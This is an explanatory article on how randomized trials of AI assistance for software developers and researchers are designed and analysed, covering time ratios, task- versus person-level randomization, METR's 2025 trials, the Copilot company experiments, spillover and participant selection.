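# Design choices in randomized trials of AI assistance for expert engineers and researchers

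## What does a trial of AI assistance measure, and how is one run?

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures how much access to AI tools changes the speed or output of people at work. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, and then compare the work done under the two conditions. The method comes from medicine, and economists and social scientists used it long before anyone applied it to AI. In AI policy, these experiments are usually called human uplift studies. Uplift is the change in a person's speed or output caused by access to AI. It can be negative, since some of these studies find that people do worse with AI, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the term is therefore something of a misnomer. Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled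 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to misuse by bad actors, while OpenAI has applied it to the difference between one model version and the next.

The measured effects of AI assistance on expert engineers and researchers vary widely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programming tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers needed about twice as long to reproduce a published result by hand as they did with an AI agent, a system that runs code and carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The tools improved a great deal between the two studies, but the teams also chose different participants and tasks and timed the work differently, which also affects the results.

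### Two outcomes, only one of them seen

People who already use AI choose it for the tasks where they expect it to help, so comparing records of their AI-assisted work with records of their other work isn't enough to measure AI's effect.

A hypothetical developer has two kinds of task. Routine code takes her 60 minutes by hand and 30 with AI. Debugging takes 180 minutes by hand and 200 with AI, because the tool's suggestions mislead her. She has noticed this, so she uses AI only for routine code. Her records therefore show an average of 30 minutes for tasks with AI and 180 for tasks without, as if AI cut her working time by five sixths. But if she used AI for one task of each kind, she would need 230 minutes instead of 240, a saving of 4%. The bias can also make AI look slow, if someone uses it only when badly stuck. Comparisons between teams in an organisation have the same problem. The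 teams that adopt AI first may be the more motivated ones, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that their better results would then prove nothing about AI.

Researchers want to compare how long the same task would take with AI allowed and with AI disallowed. Statisticians call these two times potential outcomes, and the effect of AI on the task is the difference or ratio between them. Only one of the two happens, and having the developer repeat the task under the other condition does not help much, since by then she knows the answer.

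Random assignment solves this problem for averages, but not for any single task. Because assignment doesn't depend on how hard a task is or how much AI would help with it, the tasks in the AI-disallowed condition are, on average, like those in the AI-allowed condition. We can therefore use their average time to estimate how long the AI-allowed tasks would have taken, on average, without AI. With a few hundred tasks, the groups will still differ somewhat by chance, so every estimate needs an interval around it.

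The argument holds only if the treatment stays the same throughout the trial and work done in one condition does not affect the outcome in the other (an effect known as spillover). Both requirements are harder to meet with AI than with a pill. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience running such studies and heard of models that changed during a trial and of AI tools so common in everyday software that it was hard to keep a group without AI from using them.

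Assignment determines only whether a participant is allowed to use AI. Developers who are allowed to use it may choose not to, and those who aren't may use it anyway. Most trials therefore report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the participant kept to it. To estimate it, researchers analyze every task under the condition it was randomly assigned. Dropping the AI-allowed tasks on which nobody used AI would let developers' choices affect the comparison, since they are likely to skip AI on particular kinds of task. The drawback of keeping every task is that poor compliance makes the two groups work more alike, which usually pulls the estimate towards no effect.

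Allowing people to use AI and requiring them to use it on everything are different treatments. The developer in the example would take 240 minutes without AI. If she could choose, she would use AI for the routine code but not for debugging, and would take 210 minutes. If she had to use it for both, she would take 230. A trial that allows AI without requiring it measures the 30-minute saving she gets when she can choose.

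### The time ratio

The most convenient single measure of uplift in speed is the time ratio, the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI disallowed. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and anything below 1 means that AI saves time. Two other forms follow from it:

- the percentage change in time is the ratio minus 1;
- the speed relative to working without AI is 1 divided by the ratio.

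A person who takes 18% less time on a task has a time ratio of 0.82 and works 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as fast. A person who takes 19% more time has a ratio of 1.19 and works 0.84 times as fast. Equal percentage decreases and increases in time change speed by different percentages. For example, halving the time doubles the speed, but taking 50% more time cuts the speed by a third.

Confusing a reduction in time with an increase in speed can change a result a good deal. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), freelance programmers wrote a small web server with or without GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as one types. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The paper's summary calls this "55.8% faster", but 55.8% is the reduction in time. The ratio of the two times is 0.44, so the Copilot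 group was 2.26 times as fast. A reader who took the phrase literally would think the group was 1.56 times as fast, which would mean a time saving of 36%.

A ratio of average times gives long tasks more weight than short ones. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.50 for routine code and 1.11 for debugging. The average of those two ratios is 0.81, while the ratio of total times is 0.96, because debugging takes up most of the hours. Both figures are valid, but the ratio of total times is the one to use for estimating how many hours AI saves over that mix of work.

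### Why a benchmark score is not a measure of uplift

Most of what the public hears about AI ability comes from benchmarks. A benchmark tests what AI systems can do alone, using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. In CORE-Bench, an agent is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the analysis and report certain values. Its score is the share of tasks it gets right. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent that Nadgir and colleagues tested got all of them right.

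That test involves no person and no comparison with a person working unaided, so its score does not measure uplift. Nadgir and colleagues give several reasons why a high score need not even mean that AI saves time. Benchmark tasks may cover a narrower range than real ones. When an agent fails, its mistakes may take a person longer to sort out than the person's own would have, and the agent may be slow to respond to correction. In their own small trial, however, the AI had a near-perfect score and also saved a large amount of time.

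The scoring rule can also overstate or understate how useful a system is. Becker and colleagues report preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, could often write the core of a change to a large software project correctly, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automatic test of the core function could score such work as a success even if a maintainer still needed an hour to tidy it. A system that cannot finish a task alone would score zero, even though it may save a person time on parts of the task.

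### METR's early-2025 trial, step by step

This section describes one trial in detail because it set the pattern for later work and its result surprised nearly everyone. Becker and colleagues ran it at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. The participants were 16 experienced developers who help maintain open-source projects, meaning software whose code is public and open to outside contributions. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers knew them well, having contributed for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

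Each developer first listed issues, which are pieces of work waiting to be done in the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add. METR asked developers to list at least ten and to split any that would take longer than about two hours. For each issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long it would take without.

METR then flipped a simulated coin for each issue to assign it to AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. This is task-level randomization, and every participant worked in both conditions. Person-level randomization, the alternative, randomly assigns each participant to one condition for the whole trial. The order of the steps matters because developers who defined their tasks after learning the condition could cut AI-assisted work into smaller pieces and seem faster without getting more done. Becker and colleagues make this criticism of earlier trials that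 counted lines of code or finished pieces of work.

The developers then did the work in whatever order they liked, usually recording their screens. With AI allowed, they could use any tool, or none; most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. With AI disallowed, they could use no generative AI. When a developer was satisfied with a change, she submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project. Another developer usually reviewed it and might ask for corrections before the merge. The work therefore had to meet the project's own quality standards, which were strict.

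Finally, the developer recorded the minutes of active work spent on each issue before review and the minutes spent after it. A developer who waited three days for a reviewer and then spent 20 minutes on corrections entered 20 minutes for the time after review. The sum of the two entries is the logged time, which METR used to calculate its main result.

In one issue from the trial, a tool for splitting text into sentences had a bug that made it return the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer forecast that the repair would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A coin flip assigned the issue to the AI-disallowed condition. The repair took 24 minutes, and the review required no further work. We cannot know how long it would have taken with AI. The trial has 246 such records, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

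To turn them into an estimate, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the logged time, A is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, and ε is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. The time ratio is then e raised to the power β. The forecast is there because the issues ranged from minutes to hours of work, and a few long ones on one side could swamp the effect of AI. The developers were decent judges of length (the correlation between forecast and actual time was around 0.6), and since they made their forecasts before the coin flip, the assignment cannot have influenced them.

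A plain comparison of average times gives 34% more time with AI allowed, while the equation with this correction gives 19%. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap to chance in the random assignment, because the AI-allowed issues had longer forecasts, 116 minutes against 106. That 9% difference looks too small to explain the whole drop. The use of logarithms, which reduces the influence of very long tasks, probably explains some of the rest.

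Developers took 19% more time when AI was allowed, which is a time ratio of 1.19, or 0.84 times their speed without it. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The lower end is close to zero, and a method that also accounts for chance in which 16 developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval, so the slowdown is less certain than the 19% estimate alone makes it seem. A large time saving is much harder to reconcile with the data than a small one. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted beforehand that AI would reduce the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

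A slowdown seems odd, because the developers were free to work without AI whenever it got in the way. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers who were allowed to use AI went without it about one time in six, and there were three cases of forbidden use among the 54 recordings where AI was not allowed. The developers probably misjudged the tool, since even afterwards they believed it had saved them time. Some may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier.

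The result comes mostly from work the developers did in February and March 2025, using models that are now several generations old, on code they knew unusually well. METR considers it likely that developers gained more from AI by early 2026. Ten of the original participants joined a second trial in late 2025 and took 18% less time when AI was allowed, but many developers in that trial held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

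### The main trials

Two other trials, both large, assigned AI access by person. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers were given the same programming task inside the company's own systems. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) pools three company experiments in which a random subset of developers got a coding assistant for their everyday work. Its outcome is the number of tasks completed, which converts to a time ratio only if hours worked and task size stay the same.

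Entries in the last column of the table should be compared with care. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or closely related concepts. They judged the studies too different to pool their effects statistically. Ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Trial | Unit randomized | Tasks | Outcome | Result with AI |
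|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Person (95 freelancers) | One small web server | Minutes from start until all tests pass | 71 against 161 minutes; time ratio 0.44 |
| Cui and colleagues | Person (4,867 developers) | Everyday work at three companies | Tasks completed | 26% more tasks (standard error 10.3%) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Person (96 engineers) | One set task in Google's systems | Minutes working in the editor and related tools | 96 against 114 minutes; time ratio 0.79 after adjustment (0.60 to 1.03) |
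| Becker and colleagues | Task (246 tasks, 16 developers) | Developers' own issues | Logged time | Time ratio 1.19 (1.02 to 1.39) |
| METR, late 2025 | Task (over 800 tasks, 57 developers) | Developers' own issues | Logged time | Time ratio 0.82 (0.62 to 1.09) for returning developers, 0.96 (0.85 to 1.09) for new ones |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Task (50 sessions, 5 researchers) | Reproducing results from 20 papers | Session length, up to three hours | Time ratio 0.47 |

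## Should tasks or people be assigned at random?

METR randomly assigned AI access by task. Google assigned it by engineer, and the companies in the study by Cui and colleagues assigned it by individual developer or by whole team. This choice largely determines how many participants a trial needs. It also affects what the trial measures, since a developer who is allowed to use AI on half of her tasks may not work the way she would if she had it for all of them or none.

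### Why randomizing tasks gives a more precise estimate

Some developers are much faster than others. If 8 of 16 developers get AI, most of the fast ones may land in the same group by chance, and AI will then seem to help or hurt when it does neither. This can't happen when every developer works both with and without AI.

Suppose N people each do m tasks, and the outcome is the logarithm of the time per task, as in METR's analysis. (On this scale, a difference of 0.10 is roughly 10%.) Typical log time varies across people with a standard deviation of u, and log time varies across one person's tasks with a standard deviation of s. Suppose for now that AI has the same effect on everyone and that half of the work is in each condition.

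Under task-level randomization, each person does m/2 tasks with AI allowed and m/2 without. The average log time of each half has a variance of s²/(m/2), so the difference between the halves has a variance of 4s²/m. A slow worker is slow in both halves, and her slowness drops out when we subtract one from the other. Averaging over N people gives

variance = 4s²/(Nm).

Under person-level randomization, each person supplies only one average, and its variance is u² + s²/m, because nothing cancels her own pace. With N/2 people in each condition, the difference between the two groups has

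variance = 4(u² + s²/m)/N.

A trial of about METR's size has N = 16 and m = 15. For illustration, let u = 0.5 and s = 0.8, so that a person one standard deviation slower than average takes 1.65 times as long, and a task one standard deviation longer than average takes 2.2 times as long. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is then 0.10 for task-level randomization and 0.27 for person-level randomization. If AI really cut working time by 20%, the task-level trial would have a 58% chance of a statistically significant result, and the person-level trial a 13% chance. A person-level trial would need about 110 people to match a task-level trial with 16.

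Giving each person more tasks would barely reduce the standard error of the person-level trial, because u² is not divided by m. Even with unlimited tasks per person, the standard error with 16 people would be 0.25.

Information about each person's usual pace helps much more. If earlier work records or forecasts reduced the unexplained spread between people from 0.5 to 0.2, a person-level trial would need 31 people instead of 110 to match the 16. There is some reason to think this reduction is realistic. Becker and colleagues generally left out a separate baseline for each developer because such baselines explained very little once the regression included the developers' own forecasts. The figure of 110 applies to a person-level trial whose organisers know nothing about the participants beforehand, which they can avoid by collecting records or forecasts first.

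### When AI helps some people more than others

Now let the effect of AI vary between people, with a standard deviation of v on the log scale. If the participants are a random sample from some larger population, and the gain from AI is unrelated to a person's usual pace, the variances become

- (4s²/m + v²)/N under task-level randomization;
- (4(u² + s²/m) + 2v²)/N under person-level randomization.

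With v = 0.3, the standard errors in the example rise to 0.13 for task-level and 0.29 for person-level randomization. Task-level randomization is still much more precise, but with 16 people its standard error can't fall below 0.075, however many tasks they do. At some point, a team with money for more hours should spend it on more developers.

Because everyone works in both conditions, a task-level trial also gives an estimate for each participant, but these estimates can be noisy. In METR's first trial, each rests on about 15 tasks and, judging by the width of METR's overall interval, has a standard error of around 0.3. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI allowed. If AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, roughly three in ten would still have looked faster by luck, so the quarter who weren't slower may not be any better at using the tools.

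### What the forecasts add

The developers' forecasts in METR's regression serve to reduce s. Their correlation with actual times was about 0.6, so they account for some 36% of the variance between tasks. Removing that part is worth as much as having 1.6 times as many tasks. (METR calculated the correlation in minutes and the regression uses logs, so this is a rough figure.)

Controlling for the forecasts adds no bias, because they were made before the random assignment. It would be a mistake to control for something that happened afterward, such as the number of lines of code written. Developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.16). Had METR also controlled for lines of code, it would have compared AI-allowed changes with AI-disallowed changes of the same length. If AI makes code longer, the AI-disallowed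 changes of that length were larger tasks, so AI would have looked more helpful than it was.

The plain averages give a 34% slowdown and the regression gives 19%, partly because the AI-allowed tasks were forecast to take 9% longer. If actual time rises in proportion to the forecast, correcting for this difference lowers the ratio from 1.34 to 1.23. The rest of the gap, from 23% to 19%, probably comes from the regression's use of logarithms.

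Suppose AI halves the time for one 60-minute task and doubles it for another. Total time rises from 120 minutes to 150, or by 25%, but the average log time doesn't change, so the regression would show no effect. The regression's time ratio equals the ratio of average times only if AI doesn't change the proportional scatter of times, a condition that Becker and colleagues state in a footnote. The rough figure of 23% may be a better estimate of the change in total hours than 19%.

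Becker and colleagues compared their main regression with four alternatives: the plain ratio, a regression without any forecast, one with the forecast for working with AI, and one with a separate baseline for each developer. All of them pointed to a slowdown.

### How wide should the interval be?

Soon after METR published its first trial, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) criticized its error bars in *Are Developers Finally Out of a Job*. The regression assumes that the error terms for different tasks are independent. Recht considers this impossible because each developer chooses the order of her tasks, which makes them dependent on one another. He adds that the model assumes the same speed-up or slowdown for every developer.

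The usual remedy for the first problem is to cluster the standard errors by developer, which allows for similarities among one person's tasks. METR did not cluster the errors for its main interval. Becker and colleagues point out that they randomized tasks and did not draw their developers at random from any population. They cite Abadie and others, who argue that clustering isn't necessarily called for in that case, even if one person's errors are correlated. Becker and colleagues accept that clustering is appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample.

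Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different questions. If the question is how AI affected the work of these 16 developers, the variance only has to reflect the random assignment, and v can be ignored. If it is how AI would affect similar developers elsewhere, the variance should include v²/N. Most people who quote the 19% are talking about developers in general, so they should prefer the wider interval. In practice, the clustered intervals were similar to the main one. The only method that gave a somewhat wider interval was resampling developers and then tasks within developers.

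Recht's complaint about a common effect is weaker, because random assignment lets the regression estimate an average effect even if the effect differs between developers, though developers with more tasks count for more in that average. He would have preferred METR to report only the means and standard deviations of the two sets of times. That summary gives the larger slowdown of 34% and doesn't adjust for the chance imbalance in forecasts. He also asked METR to publish the data so that others could run their own checks, and METR has since done so for both of its trials.

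None of these intervals accounts for differences between one trial and the next. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, starts from METR's effect of about 0.17 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and adds estimates of how much results vary between trials, taken from collections of medical and economic studies. With the estimates from economics, the average effect across many such trials could range from 55% less time to 193% more. The reanalysis puts the probability that the average effect is a slowdown between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

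Nearly all of that width comes from the figures borrowed from economic trials, since a single trial can't show how much trials differ. Software trials may vary more or less than economic ones. The reanalysis is still a fair warning that randomizing tasks makes the answer precise for one group of people, with their code and their tools, without making it less uncertain for anyone else.

### Spillover between one person's tasks

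Recht's more serious objection is spillover between tasks. A developer gets better at using a tool after a few tries, and she is slower on her fourth task in a row because she is tired. The time a task takes therefore depends on the tasks before it, as well as on whether it was randomly assigned to allow AI.

Effects such as fatigue or the day of the week bias a trial only if they fall unevenly on the two conditions. A developer may be slow on Fridays, but if her Friday tasks are as often AI-allowed as AI-disallowed, this only adds noise. METR, however, let developers choose the order of their tasks after they had seen the assignments. If they did the AI-disallowed tasks first, while they were fresh, AI would look slower than it is. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues say they can't fully rule it out. METR had announced in its recruitment notice that it would partly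 randomize the order, but it dropped the plan before the work began. A trial could get much of the protection of a random order by revealing each task's condition only when the developer starts on it.

The data give little support to the worry about learning. Recht's example is a developer who speeds up after using a new tool eight times. Becker and colleagues repeated their analysis without up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks of each developer, and the slowdown hardly changed.

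Work that carries over from one task to another is harder to deal with and can distort the results more. Imagine two related tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand and 80 with AI. Both need the same groundwork, which takes 20 of the 100 minutes, or 16 of the 80. A coin flip assigns AI to one of them. The developer starts with that one and sensibly does the groundwork for both. The AI-allowed task now takes 96 minutes and the other takes 80. The time ratio is 1.20, so AI appears to slow the work by 20% when it actually saves 20%.

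METR asked developers for relatively independent tasks. But it also asked them to split anything longer than two hours, so pieces of the same job could be assigned to different conditions. Randomizing all the pieces of a job together would avoid this.

Spillover can also exaggerate the benefit of AI. Becker and colleagues mention that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their skill at working without it. Suppose a task that used to take 100 minutes without AI now takes 105, and AI reduces it to 80. The measured ratio of time with AI to time without it is then 0.76, while the true ratio is 0.80. If the developer instead learns from AI and can do the task without it in 95 minutes, the measured ratio is 0.84. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in a trial of 16 people, but a larger trial would not reduce them.

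Person-level randomization removes spillover between a person's own tasks, because they are all in the same condition, but it doesn't prevent spillover between people. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues were especially concerned about this in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people naturally swap strategies. A developer without AI may benefit from a colleague who has it, and the two groups will then look more alike than they should. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way such effects spread, and notes that older reporting standards give little guidance on them.

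### New habits, different work and unfinished tasks

A task-level trial fixes the list of tasks in advance, but people who have AI all the time may choose different work. Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial said they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited AI agents (METR, 2026). A developer might build a tool that she would never have written by hand, and comparing times on the fixed list can't measure the value of that tool.

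People may also need weeks of uninterrupted use to reorganise their day around AI, for example by running several agents at once. If tasks are randomized, they have to work without AI on about half of them, so they have little reason to make such changes. Randomizing by person gives new habits time to form, and the result includes their effect.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomized 7,137 workers in several industries. For six months, half had an AI tool inside the software they used for e-mail, documents and meetings. Randomizing individual e-mails would have made no sense, because the aim was to find out how people's work patterns changed.

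Randomizing people also prevents participants from steering tasks between conditions. In a task-level trial, a developer who gets a long task without AI can put it off and do the AI-allowed ones first. If she never returns to it, the completed AI-disallowed tasks are shorter on average than they should be, which makes work with AI look slower than it is. This problem was minor in METR's first trial. Developers failed to finish seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed ones, and among those who finished everything, the slowdown with AI was 21%. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because a task turned out to be too hard, and METR found no sign that the condition influenced these decisions.

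By late 2025, the selection of tasks had become a bigger problem. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI for it, and one completed none of his AI-disallowed tasks. Others withheld tasks before random assignment. Developers can't do either in a person-level trial, because those assigned to work without AI have no AI-allowed tasks to do instead, but they can refuse to take part or drop out. METR expects person-level randomization to reduce the selection of tasks but worsen the selection of developers, and to have less statistical power.

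### A lesson in noise from three company trials

Cui and colleagues analyzed the largest trials that gave AI to some software developers and not to others. The developers used GitHub Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, so the results are outdated as evidence about AI, but they are still useful for learning about trial design.

Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, randomizing 616 individually and the rest in teams of about six. Accenture, a consulting firm, randomized 320 developers individually from July 2023. Over several weeks that autumn, an unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers to use Copilot, choosing each team's start date at random. After exclusions, 4,867 developers remained across the three companies. The table shows the estimated increase in completed tasks among developers who used Copilot. Cui and colleagues combined the three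 estimates, weighting each by its precision, and the last column gives the weights calculated from the standard errors.

| Company | Developers analyzed | Increase in completed tasks | Standard error (points) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | |

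The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only 6% of the information, because its first teams got Copilot about six weeks before its last. This left little time to compare developers who had it with those who didn't.

The combined estimate has a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Part of this uncertainty comes from the outcome, the number of pull requests a developer completes in a week, which is also a debatable measure of output. At Microsoft, the average was 0.86 with a standard deviation of 1.49, and developers completed no pull requests in nearly two thirds of developer-weeks. At Accenture, the share with none was 87%.

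Because of low uptake and an early end, the two groups in the Microsoft trial differed greatly in Copilot use for only a short period. Two weeks into the trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company ended the trial early because developers in the other group were asking for Copilot too.

Because so many developers ignored the offer, the 26% is not an intention-to-treat effect. Cui and colleagues also calculated the intention-to-treat effect for the weeks before the control group got access. At Microsoft, being offered Copilot raised output by an estimated 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The offer raised use by an average of about 18 percentage points over those weeks. Dividing the 3.9% by this difference gives an estimated effect of 22% on developers who took up the offer, with a standard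 error of 22 points. Because the division scales both numbers equally, it doesn't strengthen the evidence for an effect. For Microsoft and Accenture together, the intention-to-treat effect was 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 points.

The results also depend on the method of analysis. The main estimate gives more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed more in their use of Copilot. This weighting is sensible, but without it the Microsoft figure falls from 27% to 11% and the combined figure from 26% to 19%, with larger standard errors. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, an early preview of the project, put the increase at 13% to 22% for Microsoft and 8% to 9% for Accenture, depending on the specification. The researchers registered the study only after the trials had run, so no earlier plan had set which estimate would be the main one.

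Accenture started a fourth trial in April 2023 but abandoned it when it laid off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the participants. For the 204 who stayed, the estimated effect was a 39% drop in completed tasks, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial lowers the combined increase to 21%.

Copilot probably raised the number of completed tasks, but the size of the increase is uncertain. On the log scale, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, the same as in METR's first trial, which had 16 developers. The comparison isn't quite fair to the companies, because their estimate allows for differences between developers in how much they gain and includes any change in working habits. Still, it shows that having many participants doesn't guarantee a precise estimate when the outcome is erratic, few people use the tool and the contrast between groups lasts for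 weeks.

### Weeks, blocks, teams and staggered starts

A trial could also randomize one of several units between the single task and the whole person. The table below extends the earlier example of 16 people with 15 tasks each, and assumes that AI has the same effect on everyone. It also assumes that a person's pace varies between weeks, or between longer blocks of time, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that teams differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 on top of the differences between their members.

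| The coin decides | Standard error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The condition of each task | 0.10 | Spillover and steering between tasks |
| The condition of each week, over six weeks | 0.11 | People save work for an AI week |
| Which of two long blocks has AI | 0.13 | What people learn in the first block stays with them |
| The condition of each person | 0.27 | Differences between people |
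| The condition of each team, with four teams of four | 0.40 | Very few units |

Randomizing weeks loses little precision, because everyone still works in both conditions and differences between people still cancel. Even if the spread between weeks were 0.4, the standard error would rise only to 0.13. Related tasks from the same week share a condition, and developers can settle into one way of working for a few days. They can still postpone an unpleasant task until AI is allowed again, but having them commit to each week's tasks before they learn the condition helps. Randomizing single days would give more units, but developers can put off a task until the next day much more easily than until the next week.

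In a crossover trial, each person works one long block with AI and one without, in random order. Randomizing the order keeps anything that changes for everyone over time, such as growing familiarity with the code, from biasing the comparison. Drug trials leave a gap between the blocks so the first drug can leave the body. In an AI trial, a gap may let tiredness or a recent habit fade, but a developer who has learned from AI how a piece of code works will still know it a month later.

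If this knowledge makes later work by hand take 10% less time, it biases the comparison for the half of the participants who had AI first. The overall estimate is then off by about 5%, so a true time ratio of 0.80 comes out as 0.84. Giving people tasks in a different part of the code for the second block would probably reduce this error more than a longer gap between blocks. One could also analyze only the first block, but that is a person-level trial with half the data.

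Teammates review each other's code and share tricks, so it can make sense to assign whole teams to the same condition. This greatly reduces precision in a small trial, but a company with several hundred teams can tolerate the loss, especially if it has records of each team's output from before the trial. Microsoft's trial mixed individual and team assignment, which could in principle show how much developers affect their teammates. If the benefits spread, individual assignment would give a smaller difference between the treated and control groups. However, the trial's standard errors were too large to detect this.

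In a **staggered rollout**, everyone eventually gets AI, but at randomly assigned times. Participants are more likely to accept a delay than a ban, and companies often introduce tools in stages anyway. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues regards such rollouts as an inexpensive and underused source of evidence. If the dates aren't random, they must at least be unrelated to how keen or busy the teams are. If the teams that ask first go first, the trial compares enthusiasts with everyone else. The gaps between dates also have to be long enough for people to adopt the tool and learn to use it, and the manufacturer's six weeks were too short.

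A larger trial could measure spillover directly by randomizing both people and tasks. Some people would have AI for every task, some would have it for none, and the rest would have it allowed or disallowed at random for each task. If the mixed group takes as long on AI-disallowed tasks as the no-AI group takes on similar tasks, there is little spillover. This comparison is between people, so its standard error would be large, and 16 developers would not be enough.

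## Who and what is missing when participants dislike working without AI?

Participants in a trial of AI assistance have to do some of their work without AI. That was fairly easy to arrange in early 2025. By August, when METR began its second trial, many developers had come to rely on AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some no longer wanted to work without them.

### METR's late-2025 trial

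METR's new trial kept the basic design of its first. It covered 143 code repositories, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. METR cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

The returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and the gap between the two groups is about one standard error, so it may be chance. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% reduction in time doesn't isolate how much the tools improved in the meantime, because six of the 16 original developers are missing from the later figure and the tasks were different.

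METR calls the data an unreliable signal of how much AI now affects productivity, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers declined to participate because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, but that the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI. It also distrusts the time records of developers who ran several agents at once.

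METR therefore regards its estimate as a likely lower bound on the time AI saves. Even if METR is right about the direction of the bias, the estimate is still subject to chance, and the new developers' interval allows for a 9% slowdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes the new data to suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the case for it rests at least as much on what developers told METR and on the argument about missing tasks as on the estimates.

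### Before the coin flip and after it

The damage depends on whether people or tasks go missing before or after the random assignment.

| What is missing | When it goes missing | Is the comparison still fair? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who decline to join | Before assignment | Yes | The people the result describes |
| Tasks that developers withhold | Before assignment | Yes | The work the result describes |
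| Tasks that developers leave unfinished | After assignment | Only if the losses are alike in both conditions | The estimate itself may be wrong |

A developer who withholds a task from the trial doesn't know whether AI would have been allowed for it. Her decision can't make the AI-allowed tasks harder or easier than the AI-disallowed ones, so the result is still valid for the tasks she did submit. But if she abandons a task because she can't use AI for it, she removes it only from the AI-disallowed group. The two groups of tasks then differ, and the result may be wrong even for the people and tasks in the trial.

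People who quote a trial usually apply its result beyond the developers and tasks it covered. The result can therefore mislead readers when some developers refuse to take part or participants withhold some tasks, even if it is correct for the work the trial covered. If a quarter of developers refuse, and AI would halve their working time while saving everyone else 10%, the trial correctly finds a 10% saving for its participants. The average saving for all developers, if they have equal amounts of work, is 20%.

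### Developers who decline

In METR's first trial, no developer raised concerns during recruitment about working without AI, as far as Becker and colleagues know. One developer said afterwards that he was unlikely to join a future trial because he didn't want to do half his work without AI. METR also removed one developer for widespread cheating in his first set of tasks. Excluding all of his work kept the comparison fair, but it also removed someone who apparently would not or could not follow the rules.

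The pay cut probably made refusals more common in the second trial. A developer who values her time at $100 an hour might have a task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. If she is randomly assigned to work without AI, she spends 18 extra hours, which are worth $1,800 to her. At $150 an hour, the trial pays her $2,700 for those hours, so she comes out $900 ahead. At $50 an hour, it pays her $900, so she loses $900. This loss grows with the time AI would have saved, so low pay especially discourages the developers who gain most from AI.

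METR believes that higher expectations of AI did more than lower pay to increase selection. That is plausible, but both changed between the trials, so the data can't separate their effects. A future trial could separate them by randomly assigning the pay rate offered to each candidate. If the developers who join only at the higher rate gain more from AI, then the pay rate affects the trial's result.

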